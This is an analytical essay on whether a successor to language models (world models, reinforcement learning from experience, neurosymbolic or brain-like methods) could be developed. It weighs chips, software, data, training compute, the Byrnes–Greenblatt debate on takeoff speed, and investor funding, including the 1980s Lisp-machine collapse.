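Reinforcement learning from experience means learning by trial and error from the beginning, without first imitating human text. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go and chess programs, left in 2026 to pursue it at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. The network's calculations suit accelerators, and many copies can practise at the same time. The simulated worlds they practise in often suit accelerators less well, because ordinary software has many branches and runs better on ordinary processors.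 Practice in the real world cannot go faster than real time. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation, which Transformer compares to hundreds of human lifetimes. Collecting real-world experience in parallel requires building a fleet of vehicles or robots.

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or concepts that a program can manipulate. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, thinks that people reason with a graph of concepts that they keep revising, and that language models cannot invent truly new ideas because their weights are fixed after training. Cao's remedy is to attach a symbolic procedure to a language model. The effect of this addition is still unclear. The company presented a strong but flexible printed sheet, modelled on a butterfly's wing, but when two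 of Transformer's journalists gave Claude the same problem, it produced something similar.

Existing chips already suit the language-model part of such a system, but the symbolic part involves branching and irregular memory access. *FastOmniTMAE* (2026) reports that the Tsetlin machine, a method that learns logical rules, performed poorly on GPUs compared with deep learning, even on one of Nvidia's high-end systems. This is because GPUs devote most of their circuits to multiplying and adding and few to operations such as AND and XOR. By Amdahl's law, if the symbolic part takes 10% of the time and accelerators cannot speed it up, they can make the whole system at most ten times faster. Ordinary processors could run the symbolic part, and data centres have plenty of them.

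Brain-like algorithms are the hardest to assess, because nobody has one that works at scale. Neurons fire rarely and at irregular times, and each connection seems to change mainly in response to nearby activity, whereas backpropagation depends on the error of the whole network. A GPU can simulate the way the brain works, but most of its circuits would be idle at any given moment. A brain-like learner might also take in one experience at a time, which would rule out large batches. If Byrnes is right that such an algorithm could run on a single gaming GPU, this inefficiency would hardly matter.

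### PyTorch, JAX and the software around them

Byrnes counted better software among the resources that would speed up a successor, but several people challenged this in the discussion with Bouchard. One objection was that researchers were not really short of such tools in 2018, since PyTorch had its public release in January 2017 and JAX in December 2018. Byrnes answered that the tools are much better now. For example, a feature added to PyTorch in 2023 makes some programs run up to twice as fast, and there is far more free software for managing large training jobs, saving their progress and spotting problems.

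A more serious objection was that engineers have tuned all this for the present kind of AI. One participant compared Byrnes to someone in 2020 who expected years of work on Google searches to make training on big data instantaneous. Byrnes thought the comparison supported him. Between about 2010 and 2015, engineers built cloud computing tools such as Docker and Kubernetes, which package programs and distribute them across many machines. Deep learning later advanced faster because of these tools, although Byrnes could not say by how much. Someone accepted this point for general-purpose tools but doubted that PyTorch would be much use outside deep learning. Byrnes answered that people already use JAX for calculations unrelated to deep learning.

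Danieli and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both had to write their own low-level GPU code for serial networks, because the standard routines ran these networks badly. Both teams could keep most of the software above that level, though Mishra and colleagues also had to work out how to divide the new layers among several GPUs. Danieli and colleagues released ParaRNN as an add-on to PyTorch, so other researchers can write down the formula for a new serial network and let the library make it parallel.

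A successor within deep learning would mostly need new low-level routines, which might take a good team months to write. A method that did not learn by backpropagation could reuse much less of the existing software, because PyTorch and JAX are useful mainly for automating backpropagation. The tools for running a cluster would still be useful.

### Data that language-model companies do not have

A new method needs the right kind of data, however many chips it has. Language models could learn from the trillions of words people had already put online. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Reaching the equivalent of GPT-3 would take far more data, ideally first-person videos of people doing ordinary tasks. These are much scarcer than text, and some start-ups now pay people to cook and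 do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

A rough calculation suggests that money could solve much of this problem. If 10,000 people each recorded four hours of video a day for 250 days, they would produce ten million hours. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $200 million, not much more than the $170 million for the large training run in the worked example. But the recording would take a year, and more chips would not shorten it.

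The established companies also have some of what they would need. Google owns YouTube, and several language-model companies have trained video generators. But ordinary video lacks a record of the actions behind it, such as the forces that a hand applies to a jar. Meta's 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2 suggests that a model may need only a small amount of this data. Meta first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, and then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict how actions change a scene. The robot's tasks were simple, such as picking things up and putting them down, and harder skills may need far more recordings.

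Existing text can sometimes supply the actions too. Keiblinger generated training data from Git histories, which store every saved change to a program, by reconstructing how someone might have typed each change in an editor. This works for software because programmers keep such complete records, which people don't do for household tasks such as laundry.

Reinforcement learning from experience needs no human data, but it does need environments to practise in. AlphaZero could generate unlimited experience because the rules of chess and Go fit in a short program. Companies have built many practice environments for reasoning models, and a successor could use them once it had some basic competence. Open-ended tasks with no clear right answer are much harder to simulate.

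On present evidence, the four candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Candidate | Chips | Software | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models such as JEPA | Good fit now, but worse if the model must update its record of a scene step by step | Most of it carries over | Plenty of ordinary video, but few records of actions |
| Reinforcement learning from experience | Good fit for the network; simulators often need ordinary processors | Training tools carry over, but simulators need much new work | The system generates its own, if it has a rich enough world to practise in |
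| Neurosymbolic systems | Good fit for the language model, poor for the symbolic part | The language model's tools carry over; the symbolic part needs others | Existing text, plus rules or concepts in a form that a program can use |
| Brain-like algorithms | Probably inefficient, which may not matter if they need little compute | Mainly the tools for running clusters | Perhaps little, but as a continuous stream of experience |

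## How much compute a successor would need

A poor fit between a method and the available chips matters little if the method needs few chips. That depends on the stage, because researchers use some compute to find a method, more to show that it works at scale, and usually far more to train the final system. GPT-3, which persuaded much of the field that the transformer worked at scale, took almost 8,000 times as much compute as the 2017 transformer experiments, and today's leading models take roughly 300 times as much as GPT-3.

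### Finding a method

Barnett tried to measure the first of these amounts. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. They include the transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, and ways of dividing a calculation among chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and worked out how fast the hardware was.

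A group with no more than eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they calculate the same result faster and a short test is enough to check them. The transformer's inventors used a machine with about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s. Even ZeRO, the memory-sharing technique, needed the capacity of only about 50 H100s.

Barnett points out that this method overstates how much a limit on chips would have held people back, because they could have run their machines for longer or designed smaller experiments. The missing data on failed experiments biases the result the other way. A bigger problem here is that most of the 36 are refinements and only one, the transformer, is much like a successor, which makes it hard to generalise.

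The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also become about 2.1 times as powerful each year, much faster than the price of compute has fallen. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will come from a group using around 1,000 H100s, which a start-up can rent. Researchers may have used some of the extra hardware because it was available, not because they needed it.

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he argued from past breakthroughs that proving an idea takes relatively little compute. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough compute for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. Now, he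 said, enough compute to prove an idea is widely available, and there are more companies than ideas. He accepts that far more compute still helps a company that wants to build the best possible system.

Sutskever has an interest in this being true, since SSI had raised $3 billion while OpenAI, as Patel pointed out, was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. His emphasis was also different in the late 2010s, when he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly in a message at OpenAI, and thought that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. Still, a third of SSI's money would rent about 45,000 H100s for a year. A group with that much compute is hardly short of what it needs to find a method, even if its rivals have much more.

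### Showing that it works at scale

Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous straight away. He said researchers adopted it because it kept working as they gave it more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would fail when scaled up.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well small tests answer that question. It compares how much compute transformers and LSTMs of several small sizes, up to 29 million parameters, needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extending the curves gives a ratio of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper treats as typical of notable models in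 2023.

The ratio grows because the two methods' losses fall at different rates. If loss follows the power law L = a × C^(−b), with a larger exponent b for the new method than for the old one, then the new method's advantage is

gain = k × C^(1 − b_old / b_new)

where C is the compute that the old method uses and k is a constant. When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. When they differ, the gain keeps growing, and nothing in the formula requires it to start above 1.

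Suppose that b_old is three quarters of b_new, so that the gain grows as C^0.25, and that at 10^18 FLOP the new method is only half as efficient as the old one. A researcher who tested it at that size would probably drop it. The two methods would be equally efficient at 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the new one would be 16 times as efficient at 10^24 and 50 times at 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods like this, and conclude that limits on compute could prevent people from discovering a good method as well as from using it.

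The transformer's advantage, by contrast, was large enough to notice on a single machine. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from the original translation results. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18. The paper estimates the gain in compute efficiency at between 20 and 50 times.

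Other methods do look bad at small scale. Sanderson and colleagues divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested examples of both in two sizes of nanoGPT, a simple open-source language model. The compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. Since neither model was big, the experiment is stronger evidence that compute-dependent methods do badly at small scale than that they help at large scale.

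Language models also made one large gain that did not show up in small tests. The 2020 work on scaling recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model and relatively little on more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, but made almost no difference at the scale of the original experiments. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs.

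Some training problems appear only in large runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of only 3.7. They still think work on model design mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by fixing training runs that became unstable, ran out of memory or became very slow as they grew. A test at 10^19 FLOP cannot show whether a new method has problems like these.

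Researchers can use less compute than a giant run needs by training a method at several small sizes and measuring the slope of its scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve with models no more than a quarter of the size of GPT-1. This is harder with an unfamiliar method, because a badly chosen setting can distort the curve. The team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with an older optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) when each update used more than 128 examples. Researchers took years to find the best way to scale transformers, and the team acknowledges that better settings might also improve its results for the LSTM.

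Experts can disagree about how a method's gain changes with compute, even when the method is widely used. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from this as a constant twofold, while Sanderson and colleagues classify the method as compute-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain grows with scale. It is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at only 10^20 FLOP in the other.

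The existing stock of chips would help the search most here. At the rental price and chip speed in the worked example, a test at 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute of GPT-3, costs about $1.7 million. A company could test a hundred candidates at that size for the price of one run at 10^26. Forethought argues that researchers also need less skill when compute is plentiful. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, a very badly built one would still clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it might be 100 times better instead of 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, a method that would save a factor of 3 in compute today might save a factor of 100 if people found it later and ran it on bigger machines.

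All of this assumes that the successor would depend on large amounts of compute, as the transformer did. If a method learned well with very little compute, researchers could recognise its quality in small tests, without a data centre.

### Training the final system

Byrnes expects a successor of that kind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train it from scratch, as well as to run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022, which is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP if GPT-4 is taken as the example, as he does. He thinks researchers would in practice use something like ten H100s. At the speed in the worked example, training on these would take about two months, though Byrnes expects runs of a couple of weeks.

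He bases the figure on his views about which computations the brain performs, and does not defend it in the essay. The brain is good evidence that some algorithm can learn far more than a language model does from far less data. It is weaker evidence about how much compute that algorithm would need, because nobody knows how many chip operations it would take to do what a neuron does.

Byrnes also expects only "maybe 0–30 person-years" of research between the first impressive result and superintelligence. The comparable figure in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, is millions of person-years. A team of fifteen would do 30 person-years of work in two years, which fits Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years for that period.

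That count starts only after the long, obscure work that makes a method impressive. Byrnes expects the rest to be quick because of how a brain-like system would learn. Language models became useful early because imitating human text gave them a great deal of ability at once, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned games from scratch. He argues that anything that stopped it from reaching superintelligence would also have stopped it from getting as far as language and original thought. If researchers did get stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in the 100,000 papers about the brain that Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang."

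Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagrees about both the compute and the speed. He thinks there is about a 3% chance that a small team with less compute than 32 H100s provide builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has powerful AI. This estimate assumes that the other groups are not deliberately holding back. He calls the number unstable and would go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

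That 3% doesn't cover all of Byrnes's range, which extends to two years. A small team that took eighteen months would fall within his range but outside Greenblatt's definition. Their disagreement about what the early versions would be like is more useful.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argues that people nearly always build a poor version of a technology before a good one. The first version of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts, while already beating them at some narrower tasks. Developers would compensate by using more hardware. He expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also says developers could increase the compute quickly if the data centres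 built for language models were "still just lying around".

Greenblatt gives other reasons to expect a slower transition that takes more compute. Developers could get useful results earlier by combining the new method with a language model, or by giving it 10^26 FLOP of imitation training on the best data. Game-playing programs took years to go from average human play to the level of the best humans. He estimates that even AlphaGo Zero's method would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled player's level to well above the champion's.

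Byrnes replied that imitation would probably make a brain-like system worse, because a module that made a person repeat whatever they had heard in the same situation would get in the way of understanding. He also argued that a gradual transition needs a bottleneck that keeps a method from reaching superintelligence during hundreds of person-years of experiments, even though it can already do impressive things. He could not see what that bottleneck would be.

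Another commenter answered that evolution built the brain in small steps, each useful by itself, so its algorithm may consist of perhaps twenty separate innovations. Researchers who had found half of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one that matched only unskilled workers. Somebody objected that researchers who copy a finished design need not follow the order in which it evolved. If they copied a modern steam engine piece by piece, the copy might not run until they added the last piece.

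Byrnes later looked at language models for evidence on whether first versions tend to be much less efficient than later ones. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source model, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, and roughly divides the remaining factor of 100 into factors of 8 for better training text, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for software that uses the chips more fully.

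He considers this mild support for his side because the learning algorithm improved so little after the transformer, a brain-like system would not depend on curated text, and researchers would find the other savings sooner if training runs needed little compute. His point about the learning algorithm is reasonable, but the first version still needed about 100 times as much compute as a later one with the same ability, as we would expect if Greenblatt is right. If a successor's efficiency improved at a similar rate, developers with 100 times as many chips could reach any given level of ability about seven years earlier.

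On balance, Greenblatt's expectation seems safer, since it has more precedents and does not depend on a particular theory of the brain. But those precedents all come from methods that needed a lot of compute or data, and Byrnes argues that the next method will not.

### Fast training or many copies

The value of the existing data centres depends heavily on which estimate is right. The table shows how long it would take to train a system once, on the same assumptions as the 29-day run in the worked example. The second row uses Greenblatt's rough figure for the computation in a human lifetime, and the last row multiplies that figure by his factor of 1,000.

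| Compute for one training run | Ten H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes's figure) | 58 days | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (a human lifetime) | 2.4 years | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (a leading language model) | 800 years | 8 years | 29 days |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (1,000 human lifetimes) | 2,400 years | 24 years | 87 days |

If the successor belongs in the lower half of the table, developing it would require a large cluster. Developers who already had one could train an inefficient first version at once, without waiting for better algorithms or building a new data centre.

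In the upper half, the giant cluster saves at most nine days compared with 1,000 rented chips. A group with a good idea would therefore not have been waiting for compute. The language model boom would have done little to speed up its final training run, though spare chips could still help with the search.

A system that learns on a few chips probably also runs on a few chips, so the world's existing chips could run a great many copies. If one H100-equivalent runs one copy at human speed, the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold by late 2026 could run 50 million copies, about the population of South Korea. That assumption is cautious by Byrnes's standards, since he thinks a gaming GPU would be enough. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run 1.7 million copies, based on Epoch AI's figures. A start-up that had rented 1,000 chips to train the system could use them to run 1,000 copies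 the same day, at $2.50 an hour each.

One copy per chip is a plausible ratio even for present systems. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million frontier language model agents at once. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will reach about 130 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which works out to 0.25 to 1.3 agents per H100-equivalent.

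All copies of a language model share the same weights, so a chip can read the weights once and use them for many conversations. A brain-like successor might lack this advantage. If each copy kept learning from its own experience, as Byrnes expects, its weights would soon differ from the other copies' and it would need its own memory. That would rule out much of the sharing, but a copy small enough for a gaming GPU would still fit on an H100.

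The whole stock of chips would not be available on the first day, because the successor's inventors would control only a small part of it and most of the rest would already be in commercial use. But if a copy could do an expert's job for $2.50 an hour, its owners could outbid almost all other users of the chips until rental prices rose to match. Byrnes expects enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies almost as soon as AGI exists. On the assumption used here, reaching that number would take several more years of growth in the stock, or software that could run several copies on each chip.

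A successor that took a lot of compute to train could also end up with many copies. Dario Amodei, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expects the machines that train a very powerful model to be able to run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He has language models in mind, which take far more compute to train than to run. The inefficient first version that Greenblatt describes might also take a lot of compute to run. If each copy needed 1,000 H100s, the cluster that trained it could run only 100 copies, and all the world's accelerators together could run 50,000. Each tenfold improvement in efficiency would allow ten times as many copies on the same chips, and the first copies could help find those improvements.

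## Whether investors would pay for a successor

Someone has to fund a successor until it earns money, without knowing whether it will. One run at 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million at the rental price in the worked example, and the failures before it would cost more. Investors have already risked more than that on methods that might replace language models, even while language models were still improving.

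### What investors have paid for alternatives

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised the most. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Seven months later it raised another $2 billion, and CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation* noted that it still had no product. Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (2026) reported that Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion. These add up to $8 billion, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion.

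The next largest sum, $1.1 billion, went to Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. It was Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding), according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), and more than Google reportedly paid for all of DeepMind in 2014. The other figures in the table come from Transformer.

| Company | Stated aim | Money raised | Valuation |
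|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence, by a method it keeps secret | $8 billion, September 2024 to July 2026 | $32 billion in 2025 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning, without human data | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | About $5 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict the results of actions | Over $1 billion, 2026 | Not given |
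| World Labs | World models | $1 billion, 2026 | $5 billion |
| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million, 2026 | $1.45 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic AI for scientific research | $13.5 million, March 2026 | Not given |

Together the six have raised about $11.4 billion, and SSI accounts for 70% of it. It is uncertain whether SSI belongs on the list. Nvidia (2026) described SSI's work as a new research direction, but Globes reported in August 2026 that SSI was about to unveil a language model whose weights keep changing as it reads. That might be an improved language model rather than a successor. Without SSI, the total is about $3.4 billion.

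AMI Labs is the clearest bet against language models. LeCun left Meta to build world models there and considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The company raised its money without any plans for revenue.

Investors were still interested in the autumn. In September, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) described a company whose founders had worked on Genie, DeepMind's world model. In early December, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for a start-up called Discovery Loop, according to a Financial Times story relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That round does not belong in the total, because Dean's stated aim is to speed up science with AI, which does not require replacing language models.

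Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Valuations can also mislead. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Forbes article, explains that Ineffable raised its money in two parts. Sequoia and others first put in $11 million, at a valuation of about $55 million before the new money. About a month later, investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. The roughly seventyfold rise did not reflect an equal improvement in the company's prospects, and investors paid a lower average price than the headlines implied.

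However, Ineffable has $1.1 billion in cash, which is what a research programme needs. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent about 50,000 H100s for a year. Even if Ineffable spends half of it on staff and simulators, it can afford hundreds of tests at 10^24 FLOP, at about $1.7 million each, and perhaps one or two full-scale runs.

### How this compares with spending on language models

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which compiles company filings. In the third quarter they spent $201.9 billion, or about $2.2 billion a day. All the money the six companies have ever raised would cover a little over five days of this spending, or a day and a half excluding SSI.

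The comparison is rough because the filings do not separate AI from other uses of data centres. Private funding gives a closer comparison. The same compilation, using figures from the data company Crunchbase, puts private investment in AI at about $700 billion from the start of 2025 to September 2026. The six companies raised about $10.4 billion of that, or 1.5%.

Sutskever thinks such comparisons exaggerate the disadvantage. In his 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he pointed out that a company with a popular product has to use much of its compute to serve customers and much of its researchers' time to build product features. A company without a product can devote nearly everything to research. This is a fair point, but a large gap remains. If OpenAI devoted half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 to research and development,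 as it did with its compute in 2025, that $25 billion would be more than twice what all six companies have raised in their history.

Large companies also fund alternatives themselves. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have projects on world models, and Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. None of these companies publishes what it spends on this work, so the total for alternatives is higher than $11.4 billion, possibly much higher.

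### Whether the boom starves its rivals

Sutskever also made the best-known complaint about the boom's effect on other ideas, that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". He said companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment. They know that more data and compute will give them a better model, but if they pay for research instead, their researchers may come up with nothing.

His explanation fits how investors behave. A scaling curve lets a company estimate what the next billion dollars will buy, and no alternative has a curve that anyone trusts to hold at large scale. Even if a successor had a better chance of reaching AGI, a cautious investor could reasonably prefer language models.

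In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down*, the labour economist Ron Hetrick complains more broadly that "we have starved everything to feed one mouth". He means that AI has drawn investment away from other industries, which is weak evidence of how investors divide money among different kinds of AI.

Within AI, the boom has probably increased the money available for alternatives. Huxiu's article describes funds that missed OpenAI and Anthropic and are now willing to pay high prices for a chance to own the next giant. It also says that technology companies care less about the price, since their investments often come with deals for chips or cloud services. One investor recalled that Silver pitched without slides or a written proposal, and that his ideas sounded far-fetched. Silver still raised $1.1 billion, which is hard to imagine happening in 2016.

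But the money has gone to a narrow group. Sutskever helped build AlexNet, Fei-Fei Li of World Labs created ImageNet, LeCun built the postcode reader, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo. All four became famous through deep learning and apparently intend to keep using it. Unreasonable Labs, which wants to add symbolic methods, raised about an eightieth of what Ineffable did. On Alexander's tree, investors have put a lot of money into branches that leave the trunk after 2010 and very little into earlier ones. If the successor is a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, its inventors may have almost no funding now, though by his estimates they would not need much.

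Most of the money also depends on the success of language models. Investors put $1 billion into an untested idea because OpenAI and Anthropic made their early backers rich, and Nvidia can invest $5 billion because language-model companies buy its chips. If language models plateaued, both sources of funding would weaken just as the technical case for alternatives grew stronger.

### Lisp machines and the winter of the late 1980s

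An earlier AI boom ended in much this way. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written if-then rules. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which parts each customer's order needed at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company tens of millions of dollars. Programmers wrote many expert systems in Lisp, a language that ordinary computers of the time ran slowly. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and a few larger companies therefore sold computers designed for Lisp, typically for tens of thousands of dollars each. Their circuits checked the type of each piece of data while operating on it.

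The market for these machines collapsed in 1987. By then, much cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp well. Customers were also finding that expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. The American military's research agency, DARPA, cut its spending on AI. People in the field call a period of reduced funding like this an AI winter.

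The next method, backpropagation, had become widely known a year before the crash. But Lisp machines had no advantage in training neural networks, which mostly requires multiplying and adding. LeCun's group trained its postcode reader on a Sun workstation, the kind of computer that had ruined the Lisp companies.

Very little of the money moved to neural networks either. DARPA started a neural network programme soon after the crash, but it was worth only tens of millions of dollars. Commercial investors mostly stayed away from AI, and some researchers avoided the term in their grant applications. Deep learning did not have its breakthrough until 2012, and it used chips whose development gamers had paid for.

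This history is a serious problem for the third premise, that the resources would survive a plateau and become available for the new use, but some of it would probably not repeat. Accelerators suit many more methods than Lisp machines did, and language models have far more paying customers than expert systems ever had. Researchers in 1987 also lacked the data and computing power to show investors what neural networks could do, whereas today they could run a convincing test of a good method for a few million dollars.

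The behaviour of investors is harder to dismiss. In 1987 they concluded that AI had failed, rather than that hand-written rules had failed and it was time to try learning. If language models plateau, the effect on funding will depend heavily on what investors blame. Ineffable and AMI will look far-sighted if investors blame language models, but like the last and most extravagant products of a bubble if they blame AI as a whole.

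In his survey for AI Impacts, Heninger argues that investors in a new technology pay for promises, and quickly move their money elsewhere if they decide that the field's start-ups generally cannot keep them. He was writing about a government ban, and thought that venture capital might return quickly if the ban were lifted, while talent would take longer because people would have changed careers. But he doubted that the enthusiasm that attracts both would ever fully recover. A technical plateau poses a further difficulty, because it ends only when somebody shows that a new method works, and somebody has to fund that demonstration before investors return.

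### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors sold technology stocks heavily in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

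Private investors kept investing. In early December Cognition, which makes a coding agent, raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, three times its value in May (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation*). It was the company's third round of the year. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) counted $9.5 billion in 30 notable American rounds, not all of them for AI, in the week ending 5 December. Dean's $1.2 billion came at about the same time.

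So a fall of this size does not stop investors from backing either language-model products or unproven research companies. But it was a mild test, because shareholders were worried about financing and returns on spending, and nobody had shown that language models had stopped improving. Private funding had also been shrinking before the fall, from $242 billion in the first quarter to $102 billion in the third, by AIAIAI.FYI's count, though a few very large rounds can distort a quarter's total.

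The companies' spending commitments could make a crash after a plateau much worse. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue. They make sense if revenue keeps growing quickly, which a plateau would put in doubt. Debt adds to the danger. The Bulletin's article reported in late 2025 that companies were taking on $100 billion of AI-related debt every quarter, and that some were using complicated arrangements that can hide who bears the risk.

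These commitments would oblige Anthropic to keep paying for an enormous amount of compute, whether or not larger language models were worth training. Its researchers could then use that compute to try possible successors at almost no extra cost. If Anthropic could not pay, it would have to renegotiate or go bankrupt, and its research budget would probably be among the first things cut.

### If language models stall but stay profitable

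This case is good for a successor, because the companies that know most about training large systems would have money and a reason to look for something new. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind when the publication Transformer quoted him, had already put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%.

One percent of the four big companies' capital spending, at the rate of late 2026, is $8 billion a year, which would match SSI's total funding every year. A plateau would probably reduce total spending, since there would be less reason to build larger data centres, but it would also free much of the research budget. It seems a reasonable guess that alternatives would get $5 billion to $20 billion a year before any of them had produced a convincing result. That much would pay for thousands of medium-sized tests.

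Language models might stay popular without staying profitable. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that a technology can transform the economy while the companies that make it fail to earn back their investment. Free models are only months behind the best ones, so a rival can rent GPUs, run a free model and undercut the leaders. If progress plateaued, the free models would catch up and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models.

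Google, Microsoft and Amazon could survive that, since they have other large businesses and rent out the chips that everyone uses. OpenAI and Anthropic would be at much greater risk. Fewer companies would therefore be funding a successor, so the search for one would cover fewer ideas.

### If language models stall and the market crashes

Venture funding would shrink fastest. After the dot-com crash, annual venture investment in the United States fell about 80% between 2000 and 2002. Private investment in AI was running at about $400 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so an 80% fall would leave about $80 billion a year. If alternatives kept their 1.5% share, they would receive $1.2 billion a year, roughly as much as Ineffable raised in one round.

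That would still buy seven full-scale runs a year at the old rental price, and more if the crash lowered that price. The main uncertainty is the share. It could rise if disappointed investors looked for something different, or fall close to zero if they behaved as they did in 1987.

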